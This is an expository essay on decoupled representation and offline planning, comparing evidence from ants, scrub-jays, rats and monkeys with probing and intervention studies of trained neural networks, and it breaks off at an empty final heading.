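# Decoupled representation and offline planning in animals and in trained neural networks

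## What makes a representation decoupled and planning offline

A decoupled representation is an internal state, in an animal or a machine, that carries information about the world and can guide many actions without triggering any of them by itself. Offline planning uses such information to work out the results of possible actions before taking any of them, so a creature that can do this avoids some of the dangers of trial and error.

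An ant and a jay illustrate the difference that decoupling makes. A harvester ant that finds a decaying nestmate carries the corpse to the colony's refuse pile, and a dab of oleic acid, a fatty acid, can trigger the same behaviour. A western scrub-jay remembers where it has hidden a nut. It can later use that memory to find and eat the nut or, as *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* describes, to move it somewhere safer once a bird that watched the hiding has left.

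An ant's response to a corpse can look mechanical. Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, daubed squares of filter paper with an extract of ant corpses, and the first workers to meet the squares carried them to the refuse pile. Workers did the same with treated seeds, which they would normally store or ignore, and on three occasions with treated live ants. The live ants walked back to the nest and their nestmates carried them off again, repeatedly, for an hour or two. Of the pure chemicals the team tried, only oleic acid produced the response.

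The ant that always removes whatever smells of oleic acid is best taken as an idealisation. Gordon (1983), in *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, offered papers treated with oleic acid to four colonies. The ants took 45% of them to the refuse pile and 49% into the nest, as if they were food. They tended to take the papers to the refuse pile when many ants were doing refuse work or nest maintenance, and into the nest when many were feeding or gathering in groups. Gordon recorded whole colonies, not single ants, so foragers and refuse workers may each have had one fixed response.

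### The tie to the stimulus and the tie to the response

In the idealised ant, the internal state arises only when the ant smells the acid, and it leads only to carrying. The jay's memory has neither restriction. Stimulus-independence is the ability to activate or use a representation when nothing currently perceived prompts it. Response breadth is the range of different behaviours that one internal state can help to guide, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny made it central to a theory of how belief evolved.

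A representation can depend on a present stimulus without being tied to a single response, and the reverse is also possible. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, describes a cat that hears a crunching sound in a closet and takes it that there is a mouse inside. The cat might wait, creep closer or paw at the door, so its representation of the mouse has some response breadth, but it was prompted by a sound. Conversely, an animal might keep track of the direction of its burrow without seeing or smelling it, but use that record only to run home. A philosophy blog post, *Decoupled Representation* (2005), makes the same point against Sterelny's suggestion that decoupling is simply very broad response. It argues that an animal could choose among many options based on a present stimulus, or use long-term memory to make a yes-or-no decision. Independence from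 present stimuli and response breadth may well evolve together, but evidence is needed to establish whether they do.

Gärdenfors distinguishes cued from detached representations by whether a stimulus prompts them. A cued representation stands for something that is present or that a recent situation brought to mind, so an animal that sees a signal and responds after a delay is still using one. A detached representation needs no such prompt. His example of an animal using a detached representation is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves, and comes back to fish for termites.

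Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, builds on work by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp to distinguish four grades of decoupling. At the first, an animal could represent only what its senses now indicate. At the second, it could also represent something beyond the here and now if a cue points there, as a fresh track points to a wolf that has passed. At the third, it could represent a state of affairs without a cue, but only one that it had met before or had an innate representation of. At the fourth, it could combine familiar elements into a situation it had never met. The fourth grade matters for planning because a planner often has to consider a route or a combination of moves that it has never tried.

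### Planning, and three meanings of "offline"

A decoupled representation is not yet a plan, since a jay that remembers a nut may fly straight to it without considering anything else. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) offer a usable definition of planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three requirements. The system must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. Someone who recites the way to the station without asking whether the road is open has formed a plan but not evaluated it. A rat that mentally ran through both arms of a maze but moved by habit alone would not meet the third requirement, because its plans would not influence its behavior.

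This definition is looser than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers in that field have tended to reserve the word "planning" for programs that consult an explicit, separate model of their environment, such as the game-playing system MuZero. Bush and colleagues require only that the system predict consequences in some way. But their definition is stricter about evaluation than Gärdenfors's formal criterion, which requires a representation of a starting situation and a goal, and the ability to generate a set of actions leading from the first to the second. An animal could meet that criterion by running through a single learned sequence of actions, without ever rejecting one.

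"Offline" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. It can refer to a pause before acting, as when an animal stops at a junction or a network runs extra rounds of computation before its move. The processing then serves the immediate choice, and Bush and colleagues call this decision-time planning. "Offline" can also mean that the thing represented is absent, which is stimulus-independence again. This requires no pause, as when the chimpanzee is working with its hands while the termites are elsewhere.

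"Offline" can also describe processing that improves later choices and happens during rest, between trials, or while a network is being trained. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, discuss one such algorithm, Richard Sutton's Dyna. Between real steps, Dyna replays past experiences, or generates imaginary ones from what it has learned about the environment, and uses them to revise its stored estimates of how much reward each action leads to. An animal that learned this way could reach the junction already knowing which way to go, without planning there.

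### A maze with four rooms

In a simple example, four rooms are arranged in a square. An animal starts in room A and has to choose between a door to B and a door to C. B and C each have a door to D, which holds food worth 10 points.

A model-free chooser keeps a score for each choice and corrects it after every experience:

new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the next room − old score)

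Here α sets the speed of learning and γ, say 0.9, discounts more distant rewards. Suppose the animal has mostly gone through B. Its score for entering B has risen to 9, which is 0.9 × 10, while its score for the less familiar C is 6. It enters B without having stored the fact that B leads to D.

A model-based chooser stores that fact. It knows where each door leads and where the food is, and it works out the value of each choice when it has to choose:

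value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action in the room it leads to

Both routes come out at 9, so either will do.

Now an experimenter shuts the door between B and D and puts the animal in B long enough to discover this. Back in A, the model-free chooser walks into B again, because it has not made that choice since the door closed and its score for entering B is still 9. For the model-based chooser, entering B now means coming back through A and going round by C, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or about 7.3, so it enters C at the first attempt. Moving the food has a similar effect. If the animal wakes up in C and finds the food there, the model-based chooser will next time go directly from A to C, which is now worth 10. The model-free chooser will head for B and must learn the new arrangement by making the trip.

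Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in larger mazes, modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. They stress that the difference is one of kind, because the model-free chooser needs new journeys from the starting point however fast it learns. The model-based approach is more flexible, but Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) note in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* that it takes more computation and that errors in the model can build up, particularly when there are many possible states.

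The maze also shows the difference between two things that are often called a "world model". A state representation records the current situation, such as that the animal is in A, the food is in D, and the door from B is shut. A transition model holds information about which states follow from which actions, such as that going through the left-hand door of A leads to B. In reinforcement learning it is written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Even the model-free chooser needs a state representation, because it has to know which room it is in to look up the right score. Finding a state representation inside an animal or a network is therefore weak evidence of planning.

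### Why behaviour rarely settles the matter

Moving the food and shutting a door are not enough to identify model-based choice, because some methods between model-free and model-based choice can also adapt to one or both changes. One such method, the successor representation, stores the expected time in each room from a given starting point and multiplies it by the room's current reward. In simulations by Russek and colleagues, it found the shortest path to a newly placed reward at once, as a model-based method would. It failed when a barrier blocked the way, because its stored expectations were still based on paths through the barrier. Many experiments that researchers have interpreted as evidence of model-based choice change only the reward, so this simpler method could pass them. Dyna can also adapt to a blocked passage if it has enough time for replay before the test.

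Habits can also look like planning. In the two-step task, a common laboratory test, a subject first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to one particular second stage and occasionally to the other, and either stage may hold a reward. A planner works out which option tends to lead to the stage that is currently rewarded. A subject could do nearly as well with a learned rule such as "after a reward on the left, choose the first option". Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that under certain conditions model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based". An experiment reported in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* addressed this problem by occasionally switching which second stage each option usually led to. After a switch, a fixed rule of this kind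 stops working, but a subject with an up-to-date model of the transitions can adjust.

A well-designed experiment can therefore rule out a particular rival explanation, though others may remain. For example, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, accounted for 28 experiments with associative learning and a memory for caches, without any simulation of future events. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, are more pessimistic. They write that researchers hardly agree on what would demonstrate an internal representation, and that complex behaviour need not come from a complex mechanism. Their doubts apply most strongly where behaviour is the only evidence.

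### Reading and changing internal activity

A trained neural network gives researchers more evidence, because they can record everything that happens inside it. The network consists of many simple arithmetical units, usually arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights on the connections between them. Training changes the weights gradually to improve the network's outputs. The network's activations are the values its units take as it processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next even when the weights stay fixed.

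A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from those activations. Given many recordings from a network in the four-room maze, each labeled with the room, a probe might learn to identify the room from the activations alone. The simplest probes are linear. For each possible answer, they multiply every activation by a learned number and add up the results, then choose the answer with the highest total. In the Sokoban study, a probe for one square of the board used 32 activations to choose among five answers, which required only 160 learned numbers.

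A probe can succeed even if the network has not computed the fact in question, because the probe may work it out from raw information that the network merely passes along. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the network's input and measured how much better probes did with the activations. A more basic difficulty is that a probe can detect information the network never uses, such as a trace of the room it left two steps ago. Probes for future actions need particular care because they can succeed when there is no plan. If an animal always goes from A through B to D, any signal that identifies room A also predicts arrival in D.

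Researchers test whether a system uses the information by changing its internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In a network, they can simply take the set of numbers that a linear probe learned for one answer and add it to the activations, which pushes the internal state towards that answer. Adding random numbers of similar overall size serves as a control, because any disturbance may change the network's behaviour. Interventions in brains are cruder. Damaging a circuit through the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stops rats from adjusting their behaviour after outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make a reward unwanted.

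A successful intervention shows that an internal state influences action, which is one of the three requirements for planning. Habits also depend on internal states, so altering those states would alter the habit too. Showing evaluation requires other evidence, such as a system that begins to form one plan and switches to another when the first would lead to a dead end.

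## One representation guiding many actions

Sterelny set out the theory behind response breadth in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), an idealised history of belief. It begins with an animal that responds to one signal with one action, and explains how natural selection could turn that arrangement into a store of information that guides many actions. The theory builds on a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had proposed that cognition exists to help an agent cope with a complex environment. As Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) explains, this means that organisms capable of cognition can respond more effectively when conditions vary.

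### From one cue to a store of information

Sterelny calls the starting point a detection system, a mechanism that registers one specific signal and produces one specific response. A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, which helps it escape if the gust comes from a striking toad. Such mechanisms take few resources to build and run, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that come. Parasitic beetles imitate ants' chemical signals and begging gestures to get past the ants and get food from them.

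Whether a detection system is good enough depends on the animal's environment. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal, and translucent when the cues it can detect match the facts only in complicated ways. If other creatures cause the confusion, as a camouflaged predator does, the environment is hostile. The benefits of more elaborate control may then outweigh its drawbacks.

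One improvement is robust tracking, which means combining several cues before responding. A reed warbler with a strange egg in its nest takes account of the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been nearby. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, likens this to demanding better evidence before acting. But a warbler could weigh all this evidence and still use the result only to decide whether to throw the egg out.

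Response breadth is an improvement on the output side. An animal that has registered a predator might flee at once, approach it, or carry on while watching it more closely, depending partly on its own condition. Sterelny calls the combination of robust tracking and response breadth decoupled representation. *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World* (Stich 2004) quotes his definition, which says that such states track aspects of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". Sterelny calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because the same information can help an animal in many different actions. According to *Decoupled Representation*, he grants that a single cue could in principle supply the information that guides many actions. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have produced this arrangement, because single cues are unreliable and many actions would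 depend on one.

One drawback of the store is that decisions based on representations tend to be slower than reflexes, as Schulz notes in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, and a cockroach within reach of a toad must react immediately.

Sterelny's definition concerns how a representation is tied to a response, though philosophers sometimes cite him on how it is tied to a stimulus. For example, *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* lists him among those who require a representation to be independent of specific stimulus conditions.

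The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls states that lack this freedom of response "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because they describe a situation and direct a response at once. In the idealised ant, a single state means both "there is a corpse here" and "carry it out". In people, these functions belong to separate states, beliefs and desires. Someone who believes there is water in the kitchen will not go there for it unless they want some, and someone who is thirsty also needs to know where the water is. *Decoupled Representation* points out that a creature without this division cannot have thoughts of the form "if I do this, I can reach that goal", which a planner needs.

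### The vervet and the eagle

Sterelny's first example of response breadth is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle, a large African bird of prey. Depending on the circumstances, the monkey may hide, get ready to fight, or become more alert. One representation, "martial eagle", seems to guide all three kinds of behaviour.

Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith suggested another reading, which Sterelny acknowledges in a footnote. The monkey may perceive more finely than the description allows, with one state for an eagle far away, another for an eagle at middle distance and a third for an eagle about to strike, each with its own fixed response. It would then have three detection systems side by side. Almost any case of response breadth can be reinterpreted this way, since one can usually treat the circumstances that changed the response as part of what the animal perceived.

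Sterelny answers that the representation of the eagle as such is not tied to any particular response, even if the finer states are. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, calls this fair enough. But the answer assumes that the monkey's brain contains a common element, "eagle", on which the finer states draw. Three separate circuits, each sensitive to a different apparent size of eagle, could produce the same behaviour without a common element. Only the observer's description would then unite them. It is hard to tell from watching vervets which arrangement they have.

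### Adding motivation

Papineau proposes instead that a representation counts as decoupled if it leads to different behaviour in combination with different motivational states. A motivational state, in his sense, has the function of bringing about a definite effect, such as getting food or warmth. Belief-like states carry information about the circumstances, and so about which action will achieve the end of whichever motivation is active. They have no definite effect of their own to bring about. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree will lie in the tree's shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

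The tree example avoids the problem with the eagle example. A more detailed percept of the eagle can include its distance, since distance is a fact about the eagle. The animal's hunger is not a fact about the tree, so however much detail the animal perceives in the tree, it still needs something else to decide between resting and climbing. Papineau calls this sort of decoupling absolute because it remains when the representation is combined with further belief-like states.

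Hunger and thirst are enough to apply Papineau's criterion, so it hardly matters for the criterion which theory of desire is right. Sterelny separates drives, such as thirst, which signal that the body is out of balance, from preferences, which represent goals in the outside world. He thinks preferences evolved late, mainly because the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving one another, so signals of need can stay simple and trustworthy. Spurrett replies that the inside of a body cannot be fully transparent, and that tracking the value of outside things could be useful even if it were. Papineau sees a difference of degree between drives and preferences.

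Papineau warns that behaviour can still mislead. An animal that uses a tree for both shade and fruit may be responding separately to the shadow and the fruit, with a different response to each. Frogs seem to work this way. They use different visual information to strike at prey, steer round obstacles and leap away from looming threats. Damage to parts of a frog's visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others.

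Other nervous systems may share more features between actions than the frog's does. Hein, in *Ecological decision-making*, describes circuits that extract features early from raw sensory data and send them along parallel pathways. These pathways recombine the features to control distinct actions, and changes in brain state adjust the choice of action to the animal's current needs. Two actions could then use many of the same features without relying on a single representation of "tree".

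### Changing what a reward is worth

Papineau looks to experiments on learning to find animals that meet his criterion. In stimulus-response learning, a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and an action, and the animal stores nothing about what the action brings. In response-outcome learning, the animal also registers the result. For example, an animal might get food by pressing a lever when a bell rings. If it has learned only the link from bell to lever, it will press at every ring, hungry or not, whereas an animal that has also registered the outcome will press only when it wants food. Papineau imagines a rat that responds to the bell by pressing the lever when it is hungry and pulling a chain when it is thirsty. Its representation of the bell would be decoupled in his sense.

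Outcome devaluation is a stronger test than varying the rat's hunger, because hunger has its own internal signs and a rat could learn "bell plus hunger, so press" as one compound cue. Experimenters first train the rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unwanted while the lever is unavailable, and finally return the lever. The rat has never pressed for a food it dislikes, so it can't have learned a habit for this situation. Experimenters give no food during the decisive test, because the rat could otherwise learn to stop pressing just from receiving a sickening pellet.

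Adams and Dickinson, at Cambridge, first reported the effect in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated strictly within each session. The experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to one food by pairing it with illness. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the experimental group pressed less than the controls. Since both groups had eaten both foods and acquired an aversion to one, neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference.

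The rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced. Sterelny thinks learned associations that are sensitive to fairly specific drives can explain the experiments from Anthony Dickinson's laboratory, without any reasoning by the rats. Papineau agrees, but uses this as an objection to Sterelny. If rats learn outcomes and act on what they currently want, they already have decoupled representations by Papineau's criterion, long before anything like an ape's understanding of other minds.

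A drop in lever pressing meets only part of that criterion, because the rat is just doing less of one thing. An experiment with two levers comes closer. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control* (2025), rats learned over eight days to press a left and a right lever for sucrose and grain pellets. The experimenters then used specific satiety, letting an animal eat so much of one food that it stops wanting it. Researchers have also used this method with jays. If a rat then favours the lever for the other food, it is acting differently in the same surroundings because its wants have changed.

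Hunger works less directly than Papineau's example suggests. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food while hungry press less when well fed only if they have eaten that food before when they were not hungry, and so could learn how little it is worth to them then. Apparently, a motivation can guide a learned action only through what the animal has learned about the value of the outcome.

### When the action becomes a habit

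Christopher Adams discovered that rats press a lever less if its outcome is devalued after moderate training, but keep pressing if it is devalued after extended training. Many later experiments confirmed this. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes an influential explanation, in which lever pressing depends at first on the association between the action and its outcome, while the association between stimulus and response grows stronger until it controls the behaviour. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A Theory of Actions and Habits*, also assume several behavioural systems, one of them goal-directed.

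How long the change takes varies widely. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when the lever slid into the cage. The 13 rats in one experiment were sensitive to devaluation after one session but were no longer sensitive by the sixth. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reports that even after at least 100 sessions, animals working for alcohol still pressed less if they had had some beforehand.

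Animals are not always sensitive to devaluation early in training. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested separate groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training, then trained the last group for 15 more days and tested it again. Before each test, the rats spent an hour eating either ordinary chow or the food they had been earning. The rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not at the beginning or the end. An animal that fails the test may therefore have formed a habit, or it may not have learned the outcome yet.

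Dickinson has suggested that a habit develops when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much reward it gets, and that the amount of training in itself is not what matters. The rats working for alcohol got a reward for every three presses on average, so faster pressing always brought more. Those in the study by Iguchi and colleagues had to wait for an unpredictable interval, averaging a minute, before a press would produce a reward, so faster pressing brought little more. This difference fits Dickinson's suggestion, but the rewards differed too, and alcohol may be unusual as a reward. Experimenters rely on the distinction when they want to produce habits. For that purpose, the 2025 study of left and right levers used a single lever, two sessions a day and rewards at random intervals.

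An animal can perform one action out of habit while new information still guides another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had come to dislike their food kept pressing the lever at the usual rate, but visited the tray where the food normally arrived significantly less often. On Papineau's criterion, therefore, a piece of information is decoupled only relative to particular actions at a particular stage of learning. Calling a whole species "decoupled" on the strength of one experiment would hide these differences.

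Whether a rat's representation counts as decoupled also depends on which of its states is meant. Rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often without pressing. But if a brief flash precedes each delivery that comes without a press, they keep pressing, as though they took the flash to explain the extra food. Sterelny does not count this causal knowledge as decoupled, because rats have only been shown to use it to press levers. Papineau agrees and gives a deeper reason. The knowledge that pressing brings food may be only a disposition to press when hungry, which cannot guide any other action. A percept of a bell, by contrast, is a passing change in a perceptual system, and other systems may be able to use that change.

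Devaluation by illness is some evidence against this last suggestion, because a rat can be hungry and still press less for a food it has come to dislike. A disposition to "press when hungry" is too crude to explain that. Papineau can reply that the rat is disposed to press when it wants that particular food, since he and Sterelny allow for fairly specific drives. Explaining this result then requires that the rat record which food the lever brings, but not that it have causal knowledge it could use for any purpose.

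### How early decoupling evolved

Sterelny suspects that decoupled representation evolved late. Many animals know their way around and learn what causes what, but he finds no clear evidence that they use this knowledge to guide a broad range of actions. He conjectures that decoupled representation may have first appeared when great apes began to track one another's mental states. Papineau observes that this fits poorly with Sterelny's opening example of vervets, which are monkeys, not apes.

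Papineau's criterion allows a much earlier date, because an animal meets it as soon as it can use a single percept to serve different motivations. How much earlier depends on how common response-outcome learning is. If such learning is rare, Sterelny might have a new reason for a late date, though not easily for one as late as the apes, since he accepts that rats learn this way. The shift from causal knowledge built into dispositions to explicit causal knowledge that an animal can reason with came later on Papineau's account, perhaps as late as the human lineage, though he leaves the matter open.

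Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, proposes the earliest origin for decoupled representation. He argues that, properly understood, it is ubiquitous among multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition of it fails to capture belief-like representation. These claims support each other, because a property that nearly every animal has is unlikely to be what distinguishes belief. An animal's body clock, for example, tracks the time of day and affects feeding, sleep and movement without determining any one action, yet hardly anyone would call it a belief. Papineau's criterion does not obviously exclude it, since dawn may send a hungry animal to its feeding ground and a thirsty one to water. In his own project, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, Christensen looks for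 the origin of flexible cognition in representations that work as models.

In a thesis, Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's theory of control systems against two criticisms. Christensen claims that the most complex of these systems evolved as early as the nervous system. Kathleen Akins and Simon Pollon argue that the simplest, detection systems, leave a great deal of even the most basic behaviour unexplained. Walmsley holds that neither criticism calls for major revision. He concedes that Sterelny gives few details of the stages between simple and complex control, that behaviour often needs continuous coordination, and that the boundary between input and output is less distinct than the theory suggests. He then adds an account of coordination and describes more of the intermediate stages.

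The attack on detection systems is hard to dismiss. In *Agency in the Natural World*, a search for the most basic biological form of agency, Pollon (2019) argues that simple organisms such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* head for the place that best meets several, often competing, needs overall. If so, belief may not have evolved from an animal with one cue and one response. Sterelny's sequence could still serve as a comparison of possible designs, which is how Spurrett treats the detection system, but it would be less convincing as history. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) have a related doubt about Godfrey-Smith's framework, which they think may be less suited to explaining how animal bodies first became organised.

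Christensen's objection is strongest if decoupling is something an animal either has or lacks. Sterelny's description of it as "nothing but very broad-banded response" allows a reply, since breadth comes in degrees. A worm with three uses for a signal and a person with thousands of uses for a belief would then be far apart on a single scale. But on this view, no particular point on the scale marks where belief begins, and the question of when decoupling evolved no longer has a single answer.

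### What a network would have to do

Sterelny's criterion would be fairly easy for an artificial network to meet. Most networks compute all their outputs from shared internal layers, so a state that carries information about where a chess knight stands will usually affect the scores of many possible moves. The objection about the eagle applies here too, because the network might have no general state for "knight on this square", only many narrower patterns, each linked to one move. Researchers can test this far more directly in a network than in a vervet. They could use a probe to find the state in one set of positions, alter it in quite different positions, and check whether several kinds of choice change in the ways the new information would justify.

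Testing a network against Papineau's criterion requires something that acts as the network's motivation and can change while the facts stay the same. A network trained only to win at chess always has the same goal, so its play cannot show whether it could use its representation of the board for another goal. Training it on two goals would not be enough, since it might learn a separate response to each pairing of position and goal, like the rat that learns "bell plus hunger". A better test is to change an outcome's value after training and observe the network's choices before it has practiced with the new value.

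*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* runs this experiment on a simulated agent. The agent earns one point for pressing a lever and then entering the food tray, and nothing for doing only one of these or doing them in the wrong order. After training, the simulation pairs the food with poison, changes the food's value to minus one, and tests whether the agent still presses the lever. Some networks would fail this test because of how they learn. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes a network whose "default policy", the part that acquires habits, learns to predict the full policy's actions. Because the default policy learns from those actions and not from rewards, on its own it stores no outcome that devaluation could affect. A network could also pass without a transition model, since a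 successor representation adapts at once when only the reward changes.

If Christensen is right, a network could satisfy both criteria and still have nothing like a belief. Papineau's remarks on causal knowledge suggest that the network might need to have the information that a certain move leads to a certain position, separate from its tendency to play that move. It would also have to be able to use this information to anticipate a reply or to reject a line of play it had never tried.

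## Remembering food that is out of sight

Jays, chickadees and some other birds cache food, hiding it in scattered places and coming back for it later. By then, nothing on the surface may show where the food is. A bird hides each item only once, so its knowledge of a particular cache must come largely from a single event, whereas the rats in the lever experiments learned over many presses what a lever produced.

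Applegate and Aronov (2022), in *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds*, let chickadees hide and retrieve food in an arena of concealed sites, and used statistical models to separate the effect of memory from other influences, such as a preference for certain parts of the arena. The birds avoided sites that already held food when they were hiding more, but preferred those sites when they were retrieving it. This comes close to meeting Papineau's criterion, since the same information about a site leads to different actions depending on what the bird is trying to do.

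### Wax worms and peanuts

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, the psychologist who developed the devaluation experiments, tested whether scrub-jays also remember how long ago they hid something. The birds prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms rot sooner. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes the procedure. A jay hid one of the foods in an ice-cube tray, hid the other in a second tray 120 hours later, and could search both trays after another 4 hours. By then, the worms had been hidden for 4 hours and the peanuts for 124 hours on some trials, and the reverse on others.

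*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes two groups of jays that were trained differently. The Degrade group found that worms were still fresh after 4 hours but rotten after 124. For the Replenish group, the experimenters put fresh worms in the tray before the birds came back, so these jays never learned that worms rot.

Before the decisive test, the experimenters removed all the food, so the birds could neither see nor smell it. The Degrade jays searched mainly in the worm tray when the worms were 4 hours old, and mainly in the peanut tray when they were 124 hours old. The Replenish jays preferred the worm tray after both delays, so jays do not forget about worms within five days. A Degrade jay could not have decided which tray to search while it was hiding the worms, because it did not know then how long it would be away.

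The Degrade jays could have learned a simpler rule, to search whichever tray they had used more recently, because the better food on every trial was also the food they had hidden last. According to Worsfold and colleagues, later experiments by Clayton and Dickinson counted against this explanation. Other experiments showed that jays can learn to look for a food only once it has had time to ripen, which a fading memory would not explain.

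Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' ability "episodic-like memory", meaning memory of what happened, where and when, without any claim about what remembering is like for a bird. Not every species passes comparable tests. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where* (Hampton, Hampstead and Murray, 2005), the monkeys remembered which foods they had found in which places, but not when. In *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, the birds did not distinguish between their caches of bitter and plain peanut pieces when they retrieved them. Related birds in earlier studies had remembered which foods they had hidden where, but those foods looked different, and taste may be harder to associate with a place than appearance.

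How a brain keeps track of a cache's age over several days is unknown. Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering the "when"*, distinguish between a timestamp, which is the same whenever the bird recalls the cache and has to be related to the present, and an age code, which changes as time passes, perhaps because connections between neurons steadily weaken. Either code could support the jays' choices, so the choices alone do not reveal which one the birds use.

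### Crickets that spoil sooner than expected

In 2003, Clayton, Dickinson and Yu reported a more demanding test, using crickets as the perishable food. Their jays had learned to search for crickets one day after hiding them and to leave them alone after four days. At delays in between, the birds still searched for the crickets. The jays then hid more food, and before they could recover it, the experimenters let them discover that crickets now decayed sooner than before. When the jays returned to the earlier caches, they reversed their preference and passed over the crickets. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes the birds as updating their expectations about decay.

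This is stronger evidence of decoupling than accurate recall would be. A jay that remembers where its crickets are might have stored only an instruction, such as "search the left-hand tray unless four days have passed", which would take it to the right place at the right time in the ordinary experiment. But here the jay learned about the decay after caching, and had no chance to relearn what to do at the old sites. To avoid them, it had to combine what it stored when it hid the crickets (that they were there) with what it learned afterwards (how long crickets last), so what it stored must have left open what to do about the crickets.

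The reasoning is the same as for outcome devaluation, except that the jay applies what it learned later to its memory of a single event. The jay could do this by combining an association between the site and crickets with a revised association between the age of crickets and their taste, without imagining a rotten cricket.

The jays could also see the trays when they chose. The food itself gave no cue, but seeing the trays may have reminded them of the crickets. The cricket experiment is therefore some evidence that the jays' memory did not depend on a particular response, but it provides little evidence on whether they could remember the crickets without a stimulus to prompt them.

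### Four jays and two extra trays

Worsfold and colleagues returned to the worm experiment with data they had collected in 2013 and 2014, partly to answer a criticism by the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis. They had suggested that jays might remember the worms well at first, because they like them, and then lose track of them. With only two trays, a bird that has lost track of its worms but keeps searching will often end up in the peanut tray by default.

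The new experiment therefore used four trays, each with a distinctive border of Lego bricks. A jay hid wax worms in one and pine nuts in another, in two consecutive 15-minute sessions, while the other two trays stayed covered as controls. After either 4 or 76 hours, it could search all four. Because the jay had hidden both foods at almost the same time, choosing the more recently filled tray would not have helped. If the birds merely lost track of the worms, their searches after the long delay should have spread over all the trays.

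Only four of the eleven jays completed training and both tests. After 4 hours, all four searched the worm tray first, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if each bird chose a tray at random. After 76 hours, one searched the pine-nut tray first, one the worm tray and two a control tray. Four more birds completed only the 76-hour test. Of all eight birds in that test, three began with the pine-nut tray, two with the worm tray and three with a control tray, which is close to what random choice would produce.

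Total searches looked more like the 1998 result. The birds searched most in the worm tray after the short delay and most in the pine-nut tray after the long one, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.27). The effect was clearest when two ways of searching were analyzed separately. Jays sometimes poke the beak straight into one cell of a tray and sometimes swipe an open beak across the surface, and pokes may be more deliberate attempts to reach a cache. The preference for the worm tray after the short delay was significant for pokes (p = 0.008) but not for swipes.

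In the worm tray, the share of searches aimed at cells where the bird had hidden food fell from 54% after the short delay to 24% after the long one, while in the pine-nut tray it rose from 40% to 59%. This pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). If the birds' memory had merely faded, they should have become less accurate in both trays.

Worsfold and colleagues conclude that the data strengthen confidence in the earlier findings. The results are in the same direction as those findings, but each of the four birds had only one test at each delay, and the researchers ran many comparisons, a few of which could be significant by chance. The distinction between pokes and swipes seems worth testing in a larger group. The case for flexible use of cache memories still depends mainly on the earlier experiments.

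### A separate pattern for each cache

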